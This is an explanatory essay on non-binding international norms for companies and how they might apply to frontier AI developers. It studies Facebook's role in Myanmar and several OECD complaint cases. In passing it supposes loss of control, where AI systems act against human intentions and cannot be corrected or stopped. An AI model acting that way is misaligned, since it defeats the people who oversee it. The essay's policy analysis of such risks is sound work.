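# International Soft Law Addressed to Companies, Applied to Frontier AI Developers

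## Why some international norms address companies instead of states

International soft law consists of written norms that states or international bodies adopt or endorse but that are not legally binding. Most of these norms concern what states do, but a smaller group sets out what companies should do. The three main instruments in this group are the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011); the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries; and the UN Global Compact, a membership scheme for companies. All three predate current artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They matter to AI because private companies build the most capable systems and because treaties, the usual tool of international law, apply to companies only indirectly.

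### What a treaty can and cannot reach

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. If one required safety tests before any company released a powerful AI model, the companies would not be parties to it. Each state that ratified it would have to pass and enforce a law requiring its own developers to test. Human rights treaties already work this way. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official United Nations guide to the UN Guiding Principles, explains that these treaties generally place no direct legal duties on businesses. National law therefore largely determines what a company is liable for. If a company's home state stays out of the treaty, or joins and legislates badly, the company may have no new duty.

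Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the time, and the most important are a handful of companies in two countries. In late 2026, the main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose DeepMind laboratory is in London), Meta and SpaceXAI. China's include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and the best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones. An AI treaty that the United States or China declined to join would not cover a large share of the companies it was meant to govern.

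Many proposals for such a treaty start from catastrophic risk, the possibility of very many deaths or lasting damage to society. Such harm could come from loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Several developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. An international norm addressed to companies would at least give outsiders a standard that the company did not write.

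### From the UN code of conduct to the Guiding Principles

States first tried to write global rules for companies in the 1970s. *The Negotiations of the United Nations Code of Conduct on Transnational Corporations* (Sauvant, 2015) traces the effort to Chile, where the American company ITT had interfered in politics. President Salvador Allende raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1972. Many newly independent countries shared the grievance, and the UN set up a commission and a research centre to work on a code. By 1982 negotiators had fully agreed on two-thirds of the code's 71 provisions.

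The code failed because countries disagreed over the remaining third. Developing countries, which mostly hosted foreign companies, wanted binding rules on how those companies behaved. Developed countries, where most of the companies had their headquarters, wanted guarantees about how host governments would treat investors. Each side wanted strong enforcement of the provisions it favored and weak enforcement of the other side's. Some in the United States feared that American courts might use even a voluntary code against firms.

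A debt crisis that began in 1982 left developing countries competing for foreign investment, and the free-market governments of the US and UK lost interest in guidelines for companies. Investors instead gained protection through bilateral investment treaties, which grew in number from 371 at the end of the 1980s to 1,862 a decade later. These treaties bound host governments, but most placed no obligations on companies. In March 1991 the US government told its embassies to lobby against further talks on the UN code for companies, which it called "a relic of another era". The UN formally closed the negotiations in 1993.

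In 1976 the OECD countries agreed on voluntary guidelines for multinational companies. Sauvant reports that they did so partly to give themselves a common bargaining position in the UN talks. The OECD Guidelines survived the period, but by the 1990s they seemed to have little influence left, and they recovered only after governments revised them in 2000.

The second attempt came from a panel of UN human rights experts, who approved a set of draft Norms for companies on 13 August 2003. *Norms on the Responsibilities of Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises* (Weissbrodt and Kruger, 2003), co-written by the Norms' lead drafter, David Weissbrodt, presented them as a restatement of legal principles that already applied to business. But John Ruggie, the Harvard political scientist who later took over the UN's work on the issue, wrote in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human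 Rights* (2011) that the Norms would have imposed on companies, directly under international law, the same range of duties that states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights advocates fought over the draft, and few governments supported it. In April 2004 the panel's parent body, the UN Commission on Human Rights (2004), acknowledged "useful elements and ideas" in the Norms. It also recommended a formal statement that it had never requested them, that they had "no legal standing", and that the experts should not monitor anyone under them.

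In 2005 the Commission created a post to which the UN Secretary-General appointed Ruggie. The first mandate ran for only two years and was mainly to survey existing standards. Ruggie found many public and private initiatives but none large enough to "truly move markets", and attributed this to the lack of a single authoritative text that governments, companies and critics could converge on. In 2008 Ruggie proposed a framework with three parts: states have a duty to protect people against abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need better access to remedy. Ruggie developed the framework into 31 principles after 47 international consultations and a trial of the due diligence provisions in ten companies. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011.

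Ruggie succeeded where the Norms had failed largely by giving up the claim to bind companies legally. The UN Guiding Principles disclaim any new obligation under international law and base a company's responsibility on what society expects. This expectation applies to every company everywhere, goes beyond national law, and holds whether or not the local government meets its own duties.

### The three instruments side by side

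The OECD Guidelines have an unusual two-level structure. The current text (OECD, 2023) is "voluntary and not legally enforceable" for companies, but the governments that adhere to it make a binding commitment to further its effectiveness. Each government must also keep a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints against companies. A company that joins the UN Global Compact commits to ten principles and must report on its progress every year. Under the UN Global Compact's *The Communication on Progress*, a member that missed the July deadline in the 2025 round was publicly labeled "non-communicating", and one that had still not reported by the end of December lost its membership. These penalties are for failing to report, and reporting is a much lower bar than good conduct.

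| Instrument | Author and year | Addressees | Content | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | John Ruggie for the United Nations, 2011 | All states and all companies | 31 principles on state duties, company responsibility and remedy | No tribunal or fine of their own; possible damage to reputation, loss of investors, or lawsuits under national law |
| OECD Guidelines | Governments adhering to the OECD text, 1976, last revised 2023 | Multinational companies operating in or from adhering countries | Recommendations on human rights, labour, environment, bribery, consumers, technology, tax and other subjects | A complaint to a National Contact Point, which can mediate but cannot fine |
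| UN Global Compact | United Nations, 2000 | Companies that choose to join | Ten principles on human rights, labour, environment and corruption, plus a yearly report | Public listing as non-communicating, then removal, for failing to report |

### The shared vocabulary

The UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines use the same working concepts. To illustrate them, suppose a clothing company owns a dye works, buys shirts from an independent supplier and sells the shirts in its own shops.

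An adverse impact is actual or potential harm to people, society or the environment that the company is involved in. Due diligence is the continuing process by which the company finds, prevents, tracks and reports such harm. The clothing company would inspect the dye works and the supplier, assign money and a responsible manager to address any problems it found, check later whether conditions had improved, and publish the results. It would start before signing a contract and reassess the risks before major changes, such as a new product line. Because the standard concerns risks to the workers, ordinary corporate risk management, which focuses on risks to the company, does not satisfy it by itself.

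What the company should do about a harm depends on its degree of involvement. Three situations, adapted from examples in the United Nations guide, show the difference:

- The company *causes* harm if workers in its own dye works breathe toxic fumes without protective equipment. It should stop the exposure.
- It *contributes* to harm if it changes a shirt design days before delivery, keeps the price and the deadline, and so pushes the supplier into illegal overtime. It should stop making such demands and press the supplier to deal with whatever abuse remains.
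- The harm is *directly linked* to the company if the supplier breaks its contract and passes the embroidery to children working at home. The company did nothing to bring this about, but the children are sewing its shirts, so it should try to get the practice stopped.

In the last two cases the company relies on leverage, its ability to change the conduct of another party that is doing harm. A buyer that takes half of a supplier's output has a lot of leverage. A small buyer can gain some by offering training or joining with other customers. If nothing works, the company should consider ending the relationship, after asking whether leaving would make the children worse off.

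Few companies can fix every harm at once, so they should address the most severe first. Severity depends on how grave a harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), and whether anyone can undo it (irremediability). Permanent lung damage in the dye works would normally come before unpaid overtime, which the supplier can still pay. Conventional risk assessment weighs an event's gravity together with its probability, but for human rights risks the United Nations guide makes severity the predominant factor and probability secondary in deciding what to address first. Under that rule, an AI developer could not set aside a possible catastrophe merely because it looked unlikely. However, the United Nations commentary describes the purpose of an assessment as understanding "specific impacts on specific people", which is difficult when no one can identify the victims of a future loss of control.

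Remedy means repairing a harm, for example through an apology, restitution, compensation or guarantees against repetition. Where the clothing company caused or contributed to the harm, it should provide or help provide a remedy, such as medical care for the dye workers and a share of the overtime pay. The supplier remains responsible for remedy in the embroidery case, though the company may choose to help. Remedy is of little use for catastrophic risks, because nobody can bring back the dead, so protection depends almost entirely on due diligence beforehand.

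### What soft law could add to an AI treaty, and what it could cost

Soft law's most obvious advantage is timing. It needs no ratification, so it can operate before a treaty exists. The OECD countries adopted their Guidelines in 1976, while the UN code was still under negotiation in the early 1990s. But Ruggie still needed six years to produce a non-binding text, which is a very long time in AI.

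Soft law can also reach firms in states that stay outside a treaty. The responsibility that the UN Guiding Principles place on companies does not depend on the home government's consent. The OECD Guidelines apply to companies operating "in or from" adhering countries, so they cover a developer that does business in Germany, for instance, even if its home state rejects both the treaty and the Guidelines. Such a company may still disregard them.

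A treaty on AI would probably contain phrases such as "adequate testing", and someone would have to specify what counts as adequate for each kind of model. Non-binding guidance can supply that detail and can be revised without reopening the treaty. International bodies sometimes do this through orchestration, which means steering companies indirectly by enlisting private or mixed organisations to set and monitor rules.

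Norms addressed to companies may give people who are harmed a way to complain. A treaty between states gives an injured person no claim against a company unless national law creates one. The United Nations commentary lists the OECD's National Contact Points among the places where people can seek a remedy without going to court.

Finally, soft law may later become law. Sauvant cites an early, modest example from the legal scholar Christopher McCrudden. American state and local governments used two voluntary codes, the Sullivan Principles for firms in apartheid South Africa and the MacBride Principles for firms in Northern Ireland, when deciding where to invest and from whom to buy. Writing in 1999, McCrudden found no such use outside the United States. European legislators have since gone further by making due diligence a legal duty.

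Critics fear that voluntary norms displace binding ones. A government under pressure to regulate can point to a code that companies have already accepted, and companies have an incentive to encourage this. *Corporate Influence on the Business and Human Rights Agenda* (2014), a working paper whose publishers include the German aid agency Misereor, describes the UN's own history as a shift "from regulation to 'partnership'" under business influence.

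The history above supports this only in part. The draft Norms had already failed when Ruggie began work, and the code of conduct collapsed years before the Global Compact existed, so neither can have failed because of the instrument that followed it. The OECD Guidelines are a harder case, because wealthy countries adopted them with the UN talks in mind. Yet Sauvant thinks they made the draft code's rules for companies easier to agree on, since the code mostly did not go far beyond the Guidelines. The UN Guiding Principles did not end the argument either. Ruggie wrote that they should not foreclose later developments, and they recommend that states use "a smart mix" of mandatory and voluntary measures. Three years after their endorsement, Ecuador sponsored a Human Rights Council resolution that took up the regulation of multinational companies again, as May recounts in *Multinational Corporations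 in World Development*.

Soft law addressed to companies therefore does not necessarily displace binding law, but it can. If it does, governments will cite it as a reason not to legislate, whereas if it complements binding law, its wording will appear in statutes, contracts and rulings.

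## The UN Guiding Principles and Facebook's role in Myanmar

Principles 11 to 24 of the UN Guiding Principles describe what a company should do, roughly in the order it should do it. A policy commitment comes before due diligence, and remedy comes after. Principles 29 and 31 add a way for people to complain directly to the company.

Facebook's record in Myanmar tests each of these steps. Activists and researchers warned the company (called Meta since 2021) for five years that its platform could contribute to mass violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and in 2017 the Myanmar army killed thousands of Rohingya. Leaked documents have since shown some of what the company's staff knew. The case is also closer to AI than most disputes about business and human rights, because much of it concerns software that selected what people saw.

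### Five years of warnings

Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) reconstructed the warnings from interviews, earlier reporting and internal company documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Congress. The table lists the main warnings alongside events in Myanmar.

| Year | What people told Facebook | What happened in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | The activist Htaike Htaike Aung raises hate speech with company executives at two conferences. The journalist Aela Callan raises it with a vice-president at headquarters. | Widely shared posts accuse Rohingya men of murdering a Buddhist woman, and violence breaks out in Rakhine State. |
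| 2014 | Academics and activists brief staff in March and April. In July they report dangerous rumours in a private Facebook group and hear nothing back. | A false rape accusation spreads on Facebook and sets off deadly riots in Mandalay. The government blocks the site. |
| 2015 | The academic Matt Schissler tells staff that Facebook could contribute to a genocide. David Madden, who runs a technology foundation in Yangon, compares the platform to radio in Rwanda before the genocide there. | Facebook launches a Burmese-language version. |
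| 2016 | A local activist gives a company representative a "stark warning" in November. | Army operations destroy at least 1,500 Rohingya homes and drive more than 69,000 people into Bangladesh. |
| 2017 | Madden repeats the Rwanda comparison in January. In June local groups ask for a faster way to report emergencies. | After a Rohingya armed group attacks security posts on 25 August, the army kills thousands of Rohingya and more than 700,000 flee. |

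Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025) recounts that Facebook had an estimated 10 million users in Myanmar by 2016, and that for many of them it was practically the whole internet. In mid-2014 the company had a single Burmese-speaking content moderator for the country, who worked in Dublin. When the government blocked Facebook during the Mandalay riots, Schissler wrote to a contact at the company about the block and got an immediate answer. The earlier messages about people dying had not received one.

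The company did respond in small ways. It translated its content rules into Burmese and supported a local campaign for "flower speech" by issuing stickers that users could place on hateful posts. One of the campaigners later said that Facebook's software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the post to more people.

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar published its findings in August and September 2018. It called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, and described the role of social media in the atrocities as "significant". Its members had reported a post to Facebook that called a human rights defender a traitor and drew comments calling for the person's death. They described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective". But the mission did not measure how much violence the platform had caused, and it recommended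 an independent and thorough examination of that question.

### A policy and an assessment that came too late

Under Principle 16, a company should publish a human rights policy, approved by its most senior leaders and informed by experts. The policy should state what the company expects of its staff and partners and shape everyday operations. In the commentary, Ruggie adds that pay and performance targets should be consistent with the policy.

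In 2017, six years after the Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles, Facebook had no stand-alone human rights policy. It belonged to the Global Network Initiative, a voluntary body that sets standards on privacy and free expression for technology companies. When shareholders asked for closer monitoring of its human rights impact, Facebook told them it was already "evaluating and responding" to such issues, which Amnesty International considers false. Facebook adopted a corporate human rights policy in March 2021.

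Principles 17 and 18 cover due diligence, which starts with assessing impacts before a company enters a market and again when social tensions rise. The company should consult the people it might harm, allowing for language barriers, or consult independent experts and human rights defenders where direct contact is impossible.

Facebook had several obvious occasions to assess its human rights impact in Myanmar: the violence of 2012, 2014 and 2016, the launch of its Burmese version in 2015, and the arrival in 2016 of Instant Articles, a programme that shared advertising revenue with publishers. Amnesty International asked Meta whether it had carried out any human rights due diligence on Myanmar between 2011 and 2017. Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits, so an unpublished assessment may exist, but if so it had little visible effect. An assessment in 2013 would not have needed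 unusual foresight, since communal violence had occurred the year before and the experts whom companies should consult under Principle 18 were already asking for meetings.

The assessment that Facebook did publish came afterwards. Facebook commissioned it from BSR, a non-profit that advises companies on human rights. Between May and September 2018, BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there, and interviewed Facebook employees. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) ranks the possible harms by severity, likelihood, how closely Facebook was connected to each, and how much leverage it had. Threats to life and bodily security come first, followed by threats to privacy and freedom of expression.

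Facebook paid for BSR's assessment, though BSR kept editorial control. The assessment's limited scope was a larger problem, since BSR did not investigate past violations or judge how well Facebook's policies worked in practice. According to Amnesty International, BSR never openly addressed whether Facebook had caused or contributed to the harm, and did not mention the Rohingya in its section on discrimination.

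News coverage nevertheless treated the assessment as a confession. The international law blog Opinio Juris disputed that reading in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) and suggested that it came partly from the note Facebook released with the document. In that note, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, product policy manager Warofka (2018) wrote that before 2018 "we weren't doing enough" to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. This admission is limited to other people's misuse of the platform and leaves out what Facebook's own software did with their posts.

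### Caused, contributed or directly linked

That omission matters because the response expected of a company under Principle 19 depends on its degree of involvement, and Principle 22 calls for remedy only from a company that caused or contributed to the harm.

The army carried out the killings and expulsions, so the serious argument is over whether Facebook contributed to the harm or was directly linked to it. In a 2017 comment about banks, Ruggie described contribution and linkage as a continuum and named three considerations: how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its countermeasures were. Under OECD guidance from 2018, a contribution must also be substantial.

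Amnesty International argues that Facebook contributed directly to discrimination against the Rohingya, because its software promoted posts that dehumanised them, and indirectly to the army's violence, because those posts helped make that violence possible. Facebook earned more from advertising the longer people stayed on the site, and its ranking software favoured posts that provoked a reaction. Instant Articles gave publishers a similar motive. Clickbait sites appeared in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, and many of them spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. A successful site could earn ten times the average salary. Facebook also carried paid promotion for the page of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing.

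The evidence about Facebook's knowledge is very strong, given the dated meetings in the table, and the evidence about its countermeasures is nearly as strong. The evidence on amplification is more indirect. According to an internal presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendation tools, but that research concerned German political groups. A document from November 2020, three years after the massacres, does concern Myanmar. According to it, 70% of the views of a video by the anti-Muslim monk Wirathu came from software that lined up the next video for viewers. The researcher Raymond Serrato examined about 15,000 posts by supporters of a hard-line nationalist movement and found that interactions in their 55,000-member group tripled around the start of the army's campaign in August 2017. The timing is striking, but the violence could just as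 easily have driven the posts as the other way around.

The case for "directly linked" is that soldiers and nationalists wrote the posts and Facebook merely hosted them. Neither Facebook nor BSR made this argument in the terms of the Principles, but Warofka's wording implies it, and it would explain why the company later treated a request for remedy as a request for charity. Warofka also cited BSR's view that Facebook could not resolve Myanmar's human rights problems alone, given the country's weak laws, ethnic conflict and population new to the internet. That is true, but it does not show that Facebook was only directly linked to the harm, because a company can contribute to a harm that has several other causes.

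Facebook is better described as having contributed to the harm. Its ranking and payment systems were its own decisions, like the clothing company's late design change, and it kept them after people had told it what was happening. Ruggie came close to this conclusion in November 2018, writing that a company might get even a grave case wrong once or twice, but that "persistent refusal to substantially change" made the finding of contribution "inescapable".

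### What Facebook changed, and how it measured the change

In 2018 Facebook did much of what activists had wanted for years. It removed Min Aung Hlaing and other officers from the platform. It formed a team for Myanmar and had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages by November. It began deleting false reports that could lead to imminent violence and showed violent posts to fewer people while reviewers checked them. It also preserved data from the accounts it had removed, and by August 2020 it was giving some of this data to UN investigators. The company acted after a congressional hearing in April and severe public criticism, so these changes cannot be credited mainly to the Principles. The Principles contributed most visibly to BSR's method and recommendations, which included the policy Facebook adopted in 2021.

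Amnesty International objects that the changes dealt mainly with removing posts and did not address how Facebook promoted them. This is slightly overstated, since Facebook did limit the spread of some material and planned to do the same with sensational posts, but the general point holds. Meta later developed emergency settings that reduce amplification across a whole country. It used them in the United States around the 2020 election and the Capitol riot of January 2021, and in Myanmar at least once. Amnesty International found no sign of comparable measures in Myanmar before the 2017 massacres.

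Principle 20 requires a company to track whether its response works, using suitable indicators and the views of the people affected. Warofka reported that in the third quarter of 2018 Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. Its systems had found 63% of them before any user complained, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

Some of this apparently rapid progress was surely real, but the percentage covers only the posts that Facebook caught, not those it missed. According to an internal document from July 2019, the company took action on about 2% of the hate speech across its platform. If an AI developer publishes the number of dangerous requests its filters blocked, that figure likewise leaves out the requests they missed.

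Under Principle 21, companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally on their response, in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Publishing BSR's assessment was a real step toward this. Meta's first annual human rights report followed in July 2022, and Amnesty International criticised it for leaving out the software that selects and promotes content. Meta has never disclosed how many Burmese-speaking moderators it had during the massacres.

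Meta told Amnesty International that it would not discuss the years before 2017 because of litigation. Principle 21 allows a company to withhold information to protect affected people, its staff or legitimate commercial secrets, but it contains no exception for lawsuits. A company's lawyers will still usually advise it to say nothing, so voluntary reporting tends to fail in the gravest cases, where victims are most likely to sue.

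### Complaints and the demand for remedy

A company should also run, or take part in, a complaints procedure that people can use without going to court first (Principle 29). Complaints alert the company to problems its own assessment missed and allow it to repair harm before the harm grows. Principle 31 lists what makes such a procedure work. People must trust it, know about it and be able to use it. They need a clear timetable, fair access to information and advice, and updates on their case. Outcomes should respect human rights, and the company should learn from the pattern of complaints and consult the procedure's users about its design.

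Facebook's procedure was its "report" button. Maung Sawyeddollah, a young Rohingya who later fled to Bangladesh, used it on a hateful post and was told that the post broke no rule, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group. Until 2015 the site's interface in Myanmar was only in English. Activists with contacts at headquarters could also use the private group, but it failed them in Mandalay. The procedure did produce information that could serve as a warning, but the company had too few people who could read it.

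Seven Rohingya youth groups in the refugee camps first sought remedy, the subject of Principle 22, in July 2020, when they wrote to Facebook's director of human rights. After a call with the company, they proposed that it fund a $1 million education project to train teachers for children who had no accredited schooling. Facebook refused in February 2021, saying that it "doesn't directly engage in philanthropic activities". Amnesty International calculated that the sum equalled about 0.002% of the company's profits for that year.

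Facebook could easily have afforded the request, so cost can hardly have been why it refused. But funding the project as remedy would have meant accepting that the company had contributed to the harm, and much larger claims were likely to follow. In December 2021, Rohingya claimants did begin legal action in the United States and Britain, seeking $150 billion.

The same week, on 9 December 2021, sixteen Rohingya complained to the Irish National Contact Point with help from Victim Advocates International. They chose Ireland because Facebook's Irish subsidiary ran its operations outside North America. According to OECD Watch, a network that tracks such cases, they alleged that Facebook had failed to carry out due diligence, contributed to the abuses, lacked a proper human rights policy and provided no remedy. They wanted mediation, and hoped it would bring money for schools in the camps sooner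 than a court could.

On 1 June 2022 the Irish office transferred the complaint against Facebook to its American counterpart and kept a supporting role. The OECD's database entry, *An NGO & a social media company*, still listed the complaint as "in progress" in November 2025, almost four years after the filing. As of July 2026 OECD Watch listed no outcome beyond the transfer, and the complaint has produced no published settlement or finding on whether Facebook breached the OECD Guidelines.

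Some of the same campaigners have since turned to binding law. In January 2025 three organisations, acting for Sawyeddollah, asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate Meta for misleading investors. According to Amnesty International, Meta knew of the danger in Myanmar but left it out of its filings, and in calls with investors it denied that its algorithms divided people, although an internal study had found that they did. Ruggie anticipated this route in the commentary to Principle 3, which notes that human rights impacts can be "material" to a company's finances. But securities law protects shareholders, so even a successful case would not necessarily lead to a school being built in the camps.

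### How the UN has applied the Principles to AI

Facebook both built and ran its ranking software, but with frontier AI these roles are often separate. A developer trains a model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a ministry, uses it to screen loan applications or welfare claims. The Principles cover both, but the developer chooses the training data, the tests the model must pass and its safeguards, while the deployer knows which people the model will affect.

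UN guidance for developers comes mainly from the B-Tech Project, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) runs to apply the Principles to technology companies. OHCHR also wrote *The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), a report on the technology industry in general, at the Human Rights Council's request. In 2023, B-Tech published papers on generative AI, including a taxonomy of its human rights risks.

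Two more reports reached the Council in the summer of 2025. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is for organisations that buy and use AI. It deals mostly with narrow systems built for particular tasks, and refers readers to B-Tech for developers' responsibilities. The other report, from OHCHR, addresses developers directly. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, a summary of the report, developers should carry out due diligence, set up complaint procedures, consult the people affected and be open about risks. OHCHR also recommended that states make due diligence compulsory across the whole life of an AI system.

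The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement in the field, covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. Each signatory decides how far, if at all, the convention's measures apply to other private companies. A state could therefore join the convention and place almost no obligations on its AI developers, but the UN Guiding Principles would still apply to them.

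OHCHR's report of 18 June 2026 is mainly about governments. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, states should look for harms that build up gradually across groups of people, including harms from several AI agents acting at once. They should also avoid using AI, or prohibit its use, where they cannot reduce the risk enough, for example in policing, border control, welfare and the military.

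| UN guidance | Written mainly for | What it offers on developers |
|---|---|---|
| OHCHR report, 2022 | Technology companies and states | General application of the Principles to the industry |
| B-Tech generative AI papers, 2023 | Developers and deployers | A taxonomy of human rights risks |
| Working Group report, May 2025 | States and businesses that buy or use AI | A reminder that the Principles cover every stage, and a reference to B-Tech |
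| OHCHR report, mid-2025 | States, developers, deployers and investors | Due diligence, complaint procedures, consultation and openness about risks |
| OHCHR report, June 2026 | States | Indirect: a mix of regulation and incentives to hold companies accountable |

Under Principle 16, a frontier AI developer should publish a human rights policy, and under Principles 17 and 18 it should assess each major model before release. Meta, which now trains large models, has had a policy since 2021, although the Rohingya complainants argued that it fell short of the OECD Guidelines. BSR's assessment is only a partial precedent for assessing a model, because it covered one platform in one country, and a general-purpose model has users almost everywhere.

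A frontier safety framework overlaps with due diligence but does not replace it. Tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model could help someone build a weapon, but they do not involve consulting the people who might be harmed or give those people a way to complain. In a loss of control, anyone could be a victim, so the nearest equivalent to consulting those people is Principle 18's fallback of consulting independent experts. Facebook had such experts in its offices in 2015, but no one outside the company had the power to make it act on what they said.

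## The OECD complaint system and three disputes it handled

A National Contact Point can take a complaint from almost anyone, offer both sides a mediator, and publish an account of the dispute under a government's name. It cannot make a company act, award compensation, or order a company to hand over documents. Governments set up the first ones in 1984 to promote the OECD Guidelines and had them start handling complaints in 2000. Fifty-two countries now have one. The Rohingya complaint about Facebook has been stalled in this system for years, but some other complainants have got much of what they asked for.

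### From filing to follow-up

Individuals, communities, trade unions and campaign groups can file a complaint from any country, at no charge. They need an interest in the issue but do not have to have been harmed themselves. According to Accountability Console's *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines*, they cannot file anonymously, though they can ask the office to keep their names from the company. The company must do business in more than one country, and either have its headquarters in a country that adheres to the Guidelines or operate in one. A complaint may concern past or present harm, or harm that would follow if the company went ahead with its plans.

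Complainants can go to the office in the country where the harm occurred or the one in the country where the company has its headquarters. If several adhering countries are involved, their offices first agree on which of them will lead. Under the Guidelines, the office in the country where the problem arose generally leads. But the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), its annual report on the offices' work in 2025, covers 15 closed cases in which a company from one adhering country faced a complaint about its conduct in another, and the headquarters country led in 67% of them. This is partly because complainants often want changes to policies that head office sets.

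Complainants have little say in this choice. In May 2025 the daughter of an Australian veteran complained to the Australian office about Dow and Bayer (Monsanto's owner) over the defoliant Agent Orange. The Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026) reports that the office proposed transferring the complaint to the United States, where the companies had made the relevant decisions. The complainant thought the American office had a conflict of interest and asked for the Dutch one instead. The Australian office found no link to the Netherlands and treated the complaint as withdrawn.

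The lead office then makes an initial assessment, for which the OECD procedures allow about three months. It considers six points:

- who the complainant is and what interest they have in the matter
- whether the Guidelines cover the company
- whether the issues are material and backed by evidence
- whether the company's activities seem to be linked to them
- whether other laws or proceedings, such as a lawsuit, limit what the office can do
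- whether examining the complaint would serve the purposes of the Guidelines

The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a climate charity's complaint against Virgin Atlantic opens with a warning that accepting a complaint does not mean the company did anything wrong.

If the office accepts the complaint, it offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation. The office may run the sessions itself or hire a professional mediator. Either side can refuse to take part or leave at any time. What they tell each other in mediation stays confidential, so a campaign group can continue to campaign but cannot use what it learns in the sessions.

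The office closes the case with a public final statement, due within about three months of the end of the proceedings. If the parties have agreed, the statement may include the company's commitments. If they have not, the office can recommend changes, and some offices also issue a determination on whether the company followed the Guidelines. Most only mediate and recommend, and just seven offices issued a determination in cases that closed in the last three years.

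Offices should later check whether the company kept its promises or followed the recommendations, but many of these checks never happen. Sixteen of the cases concluded in 2024 included a plan for follow-up, but in 2025 the OECD counted only six follow-ups on recommendations. Two of the six companies had done everything the office recommended, two had done nothing, and in the other two cases the office drew no conclusion.

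The whole procedure should take 12 to 14 months. In 2025 the average concluded case had taken 883 days, or about 29 months.

Governments can impose some consequences themselves. About one office in six tells the officials who decide on export credits, trade promotion and similar support whether a company has been the subject of a complaint and how it behaved. This is the closest the system comes to a penalty.

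### An oil company, a brewer and a seller of spyware

Virunga, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, is Africa's oldest national park and a World Heritage site. In October 2013 the conservation group WWF complained to the UK office about SOCO International, a British company exploring for oil there. According to the OECD record, WWF alleged that the exploration conflicted with Congolese law and international agreements and endangered the communities that depended on the park. SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, advised WWF on the case. SOMO's *SOCO to halt its oil exploration activities in Virunga* explains that WWF also argued that SOCO had failed to carry out due diligence on the environment and human rights. SOCO denied acting illegally.

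The British office accepted the complaint on 14 February 2014, and mediation began. On 11 June the two sides published a joint statement, in which SOCO International (2014) said it would complete its existing operations in the park. UNESCO (2014) reported that the company also promised not to drill there unless UNESCO and the Congolese government agreed that drilling was compatible with the park's World Heritage status. WWF agreed to drop its complaint as long as SOCO honoured the statement. The final document is dated 15 July, nine months after WWF filed (UK National Contact Point, *WWF International complaint to UK NCP about SOCO International plc*, 2014).

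The campaign group Global Witness thought the promise left SOCO too much room to return, especially because the company had suggested that the park's boundaries could be redrawn. OECD Watch noted after the agreement that SOCO had still not given up its permits. SOCO never drilled in Virunga, and by the end of 2015 it no longer held the licence. But the promise bound only SOCO, and in 2022 Congo's government offered oil companies new blocks that overlapped with the park.

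Another Congolese dispute concerned 168 workers whom Bralima, Heineken's brewing subsidiary, dismissed between 1999 and 2003 in the eastern city of Bukavu, which a rebel movement controlled at the time. In December 2015 the former workers complained to the Dutch office that the dismissals were unfair and that Bralima had obtained the rebels' permission for them. The office accepted the complaint in 2016 and arranged for the parties to meet on neutral ground, including at the Dutch embassy in Uganda. They settled in August 2017. Heineken paid the workers a confidential amount in compensation and promised to write a policy on doing business in conflict zones.

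Privacy International, a British advocacy group, had a much worse experience with Gamma International. Gamma sold FinFisher, software that secretly takes over a target's computer or phone. In February 2013 Privacy International and four other organisations complained to the UK office that Bahrain's government had used FinFisher against activists. The office accepted part of the complaint and, after mediation failed, examined the case itself. Gamma would not confirm whether Bahrain was a customer, so the office could not link the company to the surveillance. In its final statement, published in February 2015, the office still found that Gamma had breached the Guidelines, because the company had no human rights policy and no adequate due diligence. The office also called Gamma's engagement with the process unsatisfactory and recommended improvements. When it followed up a year later, it found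 no sign of progress.

The UK office handled both SOCO and Gamma, so the quality of the office cannot explain why one case succeeded and the other failed. The companies were under very different pressure. SOCO was listed on the London Stock Exchange, and WWF contacted its shareholders while the complaint was pending. SOCO objected to this in a press release, *SOCO Welcomes UK NCP's Reminder to not Misrepresent the NCP Process*, which suggests that the tactic hurt the company. A documentary and a Human Rights Watch report on violence against opponents of the oil project appeared during the same months. The complaint gave SOCO a respectable way to leave a project that had badly damaged its reputation, though it is impossible to say how much the mediator contributed.

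Heineken also had a famous brand to protect, and it could easily meet the workers' demand without changing its business, because they were a fixed group claiming a sum of money. Gamma had few such reasons to settle. Its customers were governments that valued secrecy, and consumers had never heard of it. An honest answer about Bahrain could have lost it sales elsewhere, and Privacy International was asking it to give up part of what it sold.

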